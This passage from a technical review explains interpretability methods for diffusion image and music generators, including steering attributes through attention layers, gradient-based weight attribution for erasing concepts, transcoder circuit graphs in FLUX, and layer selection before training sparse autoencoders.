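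For two groups, FD is this distance multiplied by $\sqrt{2}$, so a distance of 0.051 corresponds to an FD of about 0.07. This is close to ICM's 0.087, although the prompts and classifiers differ. Steering all the cross-attention layers works about as well as steering a few self-attention layers, even though steering the cross-attention layers in only a few blocks had worked poorly.

EquiSteer in effect supplies the gender word that the prompt left out. Its success shows that the network responds to a gender signal from cross-attention, but not that such a signal normally determines gender when the prompt says "person". Similarly, pushing self-attention toward "woman", as ICM does, doesn't show that the original choice arose there. A more direct test would take two runs with the same open prompt, one that produces a man and one that produces a woman, and compare the effect of swapping their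 self-attention outputs with the effect of swapping their cross-attention outputs.

The timing suggests a difference between named and unnamed attributes. To avoid changing prompts such as "a photo of a male doctor", EquiSteer checks the cross-attention output for a named gender at the first denoising step. This check almost perfectly separates prompts that name a gender from those that don't. An unprompted gender can be read reliably only later, as the image forms. A search confined to cross-attention, such as LocoGen's prompt swap, therefore finds where a named concept enters the network, but an unnamed one may be determined elsewhere.

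Many prompts fall between these two cases. "A photo of a nurse" doesn't specify a gender, but the word "nurse" makes a woman much more likely. *FairFlow* (2026) used causal tracing and attention weights on FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3, and both methods identified middle layers that carry stereotyped associations from the text into the image. For "nurse", a search that follows the text may therefore find much of the cause of this skew. Zaleska and colleagues chose their layers using the word "person", which gives such a search far less to find, but then tested the steering on occupations.

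## How components act together: attribution and circuit tracing

Several components may contribute to the same result, such as the gender of a nurse in a picture. Testing them one at a time, as Basu and colleagues did with layers, can then be misleading.

Take an invented model in which a dress appears if its total signal is at least 5. Layers A and B each add 8, and layer C subtracts 3:

| Layers removed | Signal | Does the dress appear? |
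|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | yes |
| A | 5 | yes |
| B | 5 | yes |
| C | 16 | yes |
| A and B | −3 | no |

Someone who removed one layer at a time would conclude that none of the three matters. A and B are redundant, so if either is removed, the other still produces the dress. C suppresses the dress, but removing it changes the outcome only when the signal is weak. If a vaguer prompt makes A and B add 3 each, C lowers the total from 6 to 3, and the dress appears only if C is removed.

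Testing pairs would reveal A and B, but the 70 layers of Stable Diffusion's U-Net already form 2,415 pairs. There would be far too many larger groups of layers, or combinations of individual weights, to test.

### Scoring every weight at once

Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, estimate the contribution of every weight without removing any. They choose a number $J$ that measures how strongly the model responds to a concept, then assume that setting several weights to zero changes $J$ by the sum of their separate contributions. An earlier method for classifiers and language models estimated such contributions by switching off random groups of components and fitting a linear regression. It needed at least 100,000 runs to explain one prediction. Nguyen and colleagues use the gradient instead:

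$$J(w) - J(\tilde w) \approx \sum_{i \in S} w_i\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i}$$

Here $\tilde w$ is the network with the weights in group $S$ set to zero. If a weight is 0.5 and $J$ rises by 0.2 for each unit added to it, its score is 0.1, so removing it should lower $J$ by about 0.1. Weights with positive scores promote the concept, and those with negative scores suppress it. One forward and one backward pass give the scores for all weights.

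The scores depend heavily on the choice of $J$. In the invented model, using the signal as $J$ gives the layers scores of 8, 8 and −3, which correctly predict what happens when A and B are both removed. If $J$ only recorded whether the dress appears, all three scores would be zero, because a small change to any one layer doesn't remove the dress. To find weights that promote an object, Nguyen and colleagues use the squared difference between the noise the model predicts with the object's name and with an empty prompt. This measures how much the name changes the prediction, not whether the object appears.

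They tested the approximation by removing 1,000 random small groups of weights from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the predicted changes in $J$ correlated well with the actual ones. But removing the highest-scoring weights together is a bigger change, and a sum of separate scores misses cases where one weight's effect depends on another's.

### Removing promoters and suppressors

To erase an object, Nguyen and colleagues set the highest-scoring 0.1 percent of the weights to zero. They did this for ten objects, including churches and parachutes, and ran a classifier on 500 pictures per class. Their main experiment removed weights from feed-forward layers (the U-Net's MLPs), and they also tried other layer types. The table gives the average percentage of pictures in which the classifier recognized the requested object.

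| Weights removed from | Erased object | Other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| Feed-forward layers | 1.8 | 71.2 |
| Self-attention layers | 5.3 | 58.0 |
| Cross-attention layers | 25.4 | 42.3 |
| Residual layers | 19.0 | 20.9 |

The feed-forward weights are by far the most specific to one object. Cross-attention weights are far less specific, even though swapping the prompt in a few cross-attention layers can remove an object cleanly. These results are compatible because a prompt swap changes only the text a layer receives, while removing a weight changes how the layer responds to every word.

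Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a few weights store the knowledge of an object. But two methods that search for adversarial prompts got the model to produce churches again in 40 and 48 percent of attempts, and parachutes in 46 and 56 percent. Other weights can evidently still produce these objects, just as the weights left after NeMo's pruning could still produce memorized pictures.

Removing suppressors, the weights with the most negative scores, had the opposite effect. When Nguyen and colleagues removed them from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share of pictures with a recognizable cassette player rose from 7.2 to 27.6 percent. Chain saws rose from 69.0 to 98.2 percent and churches from 76.2 to 93.8 percent. Recognition of other objects fell by at most about four percentage points.

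The team found these weights using a different $J$, based on how well the model removes noise from five photographs of the object, so they are not simply the lowest-ranked weights from the erasing experiment. The team chose photographs that the classifier recognized, then used the same classifier to score the results. Some of the gain could therefore come from making the pictures look more like photographs this classifier recognizes, rather than from releasing a concept that the weights had suppressed.

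### Transcoders

A score for each weight doesn't show how one part of the network affects another. SAE features don't show this directly either, because an SAE describes activations at one point, and the MLPs between two such points transform the activations in a nonlinear way. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, address this with transcoders. An SAE learns to reconstruct a vector from itself, while a transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input:

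$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

As in an SAE, $z$ holds the feature strengths and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the feature directions. The transcoder therefore replaces the MLP's computation with a sum of a limited number of features. Before encoding, it rescales and shifts $x$ according to the denoising step, as TIDE does.

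Mazur and colleagues worked mainly with FLUX.1-schnell. They trained 32 transcoders with 49,152 features each, one for text and one for images in each of the first 16 blocks. At equal sparsity, the transcoders approximated the MLP outputs as well as or slightly better than comparable SAEs.

### Computing the links between features

The team traces one feature at a time, such as an image feature for cats at a particular position and denoising step:

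1. Run the model on a prompt and save its activations.
2. Replace each MLP with its transcoder, and add back the transcoder's error so that the output stays the same.
3. Fix the attention weights and the scaling inside the normalization layers at their saved values. With the set of active features also fixed, the calculation from earlier features to the target is linear.
4. Run one backward pass from the target to find how much each earlier feature contributes to it.

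The contribution of source feature $s$ to target $f$ is

$$A_{s \to f} = z_s\,(g \odot m)^T d_s$$

where $z_s$ is the source's strength and $d_s$ its direction. The gradient $g$ measures how much the target's input changes when the residual stream changes at the source's position, and $m$ is the scaling that the block applies to its MLP's output. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. If a source has strength 2 and the rest of the product is 0.5, it contributes 1. A source with strength 3 and a product of −0.4 contributes −1.2, so it suppresses the target.

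These links can skip blocks because the residual stream carries each block's update forward. They can also cross between text and image because joint attention lets image positions take in value vectors from text tokens. Once the attention weights are fixed, this step is linear and the backward pass can follow it, so the same formula gives the link from a text feature for "dog" to an image feature for cats.

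Mazur and colleagues build a graph by repeating the calculation for the most influential sources, which takes up to 1,000 backward passes and about 40 minutes on one powerful GPU. They then merge the positions of each feature and drop the weakest links. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph shows what information moves through attention, but not why the model attends where it does.

The graphs also show that the average share of total link strength from text-side sources fell from 89.9 percent at the first of four denoising steps to 5.4 percent at the last. An intervention supported this pattern. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2 percent of pictures, while suppressing them during the last two never did.

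### Placement and style

To test a graph, Mazur and colleagues multiply the strength of chosen features by a positive or negative factor during generation. In most of the experiments below, annotators compared each changed picture with the original without knowing which intervention had produced it.

For prompts such as "a red house on the left and a blue car on the right", the graph for the color red contained a text feature for "left". When the objects swapped places in the prompt, it contained a feature for "right" instead. Multiplying "right" by 10 and "left" by −10 moved the red object to the right half in 85 percent of 80 pictures. Multiplying "left" alone by −10 did so in only 39 percent, but a factor of −30 worked nearly as well as changing both features, at 78 percent. Multiplying "right" by 30 and "left" by −30 degraded 59 of the 80 pictures beyond recognition, so changing both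 features works only within a narrow range.

The style experiment is weaker evidence. An image feature for watercolor had five sources, including text features for haze and pastel colors and image features for steam and bright mixed colors. Multiplying all five by 15 strengthened the watercolor look, and multiplying them by −15 weakened it, while the cat in the picture stayed the same. The results are example pictures, without blind ratings or a comparison with changing the watercolor feature alone, so they don't show that controlling the style requires changing several features together.

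### Turning a dog into a cat

The clearest case of a joint effect involves suppression. One text feature fires on the word "dog" and has many negative links to cat features. Mazur and colleagues tried to turn dogs into cats by changing this suppressor, the features for the dog itself, or both:

| Features changed | Factor | Pictures in which a cat appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Dog features | −60 | 1 of 36 |
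| Suppressor | −60 | 0 of 36 |
| Dog features and suppressor | −20 and −30 | 13 of 36 |

Changing the dog features alone usually removed the dog without producing a cat. The joint intervention, at lower strengths, worked much more often but still failed in most pictures. Because the strengths differed, isolating the suppressor's contribution would require results for the dog features changed alone at −20.

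A test on colors controls for the number of features. FLUX often draws "a white stop sign" in red. Mazur and colleagues suppressed an image feature for red, either alone or with three text features chosen in different ways, and generated 240 pictures for each choice:

| Features suppressed with the red feature | Requested color | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention at all | 36.2% | 0.8% |
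| None | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Most active compared with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Chosen from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph's lead in color over features often active together with the red one was not statistically significant. The graph destroyed fewer objects, but this advantage shrank from 7.9 to 2.5 percentage points when a vision-language model rated the pictures. The graph's advantage was larger on FLUX.1-dev, where only the vision-language model rated the pictures. Among pictures that were red without intervention, the graph produced the requested color in 81.9 percent, compared with 62.7 percent for the features often active together, and destroyed 7.2 percent of the objects, compared with 31.3 percent.

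### What the graphs leave unexplained

Mazur and colleagues found that, for the image features they checked, the features in the final graph accounted for only 46 percent of the target's input, after subtracting a constant. Another 30 percent came from errors, which include what the transcoders failed to reconstruct and the contributions of sources the team did not trace further. About 12 percent came directly from the noisy picture and the text embedding, and the rest was lost when the team dropped weak links. Graphs for text features were much more complete, with features accounting for 84 percent.

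Replacing all 32 MLPs with transcoders, without adding back their errors, preserved the general composition but changed fine details. The final latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to the originals. The graphs also omit FLUX's last 41 blocks, so they can't show how those blocks turn a feature into a visible object.

The graphs predict the original model's behavior moderately well within the part they cover. The team removed individual features and measured the effects on others. The rank correlation between these effects and the graphs' predictions averaged 0.68 for image-feature graphs and 0.55 for text-feature graphs. These graphs came from an exploratory search through roughly 2,000 features, so they may not be typical.

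### Finding the layers before training the autoencoders

Training transcoders for many blocks takes a lot of compute. It takes less to find the influential layers first and train sparse autoencoders only on those, though the evidence for this approach comes from music generators, not image models. Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues (2026) used it in *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* with Ace-Step, a diffusion transformer with 24 cross-attention layers.

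To find the layers that control a concept such as a female voice, they generated music from a prompt asking for a male voice. In one layer at a time, they replaced the text keys and values with those from a run with a female voice, much like the swap used for signs in Stable Diffusion 3. A layer's impact is the resulting gain in similarity to the concept's name, divided by the gain from using the female-voice prompt in every layer. If using that prompt in every layer raises the similarity from 0.1 to 0.3 and using it in one layer raises it to 0.2, that layer's impact is 0.5.

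Layer 8 had an average impact of 0.49 across vocals, tempo, mood, instruments and genres, compared with 0.29 for layer 7 and 0.09 for layer 6. Every other layer scored below 0.04. Staniszewski and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.10, which kept layers 7 and 8, and trained one SAE on each.

This avoids training and examining 22 more SAEs. The search takes about 33 GPU hours with 34 pairs of prompts per concept. The original search used nearly seven times as many pairs and identified the same two layers.

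Steering also worked better in layers 7 and 8 alone than in all 24 layers. The main score measures how much of a concept a method adds for a given change to the rest of the music. Adding the average difference between activations with and without the concept scored 0.075 in all 24 layers and 0.104 in layers 7 and 8. SAE features in those two layers scored 0.118, but both two-layer scores have an uncertainty of about 0.019, so the SAE's advantage is tentative. Listeners rated the average-difference edits as fitting the music slightly better than the SAE edits. Steering every layer except 7 and 8 had little effect or the wrong one.

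Searching for layers first can miss anything that the patching test misses, including layers that work only in combination. The search covered only cross-attention, so it could not find features in self-attention layers or MLPs. Lowering the cutoff to 0.075 would have added layer 6. Averaging over concepts can hide a layer that matters for only one of them. AUSteer, a steering method that selects individual activation entries, usually worked better for tempo and guitar type when it could choose from all layers than when it was limited to layers 7 and 8. Even in the chosen layers, the SAEs left 22 and 24 percent of the variance unexplained.

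The savings may be smaller for image models. Staniszewski and colleagues point out that studies of image generators have found different kinds of concept in largely separate layers. In SDXL, for instance, LocoGen found objects and style in different parts of the U-Net, so an SAE trained where the search found styles could miss many object features.
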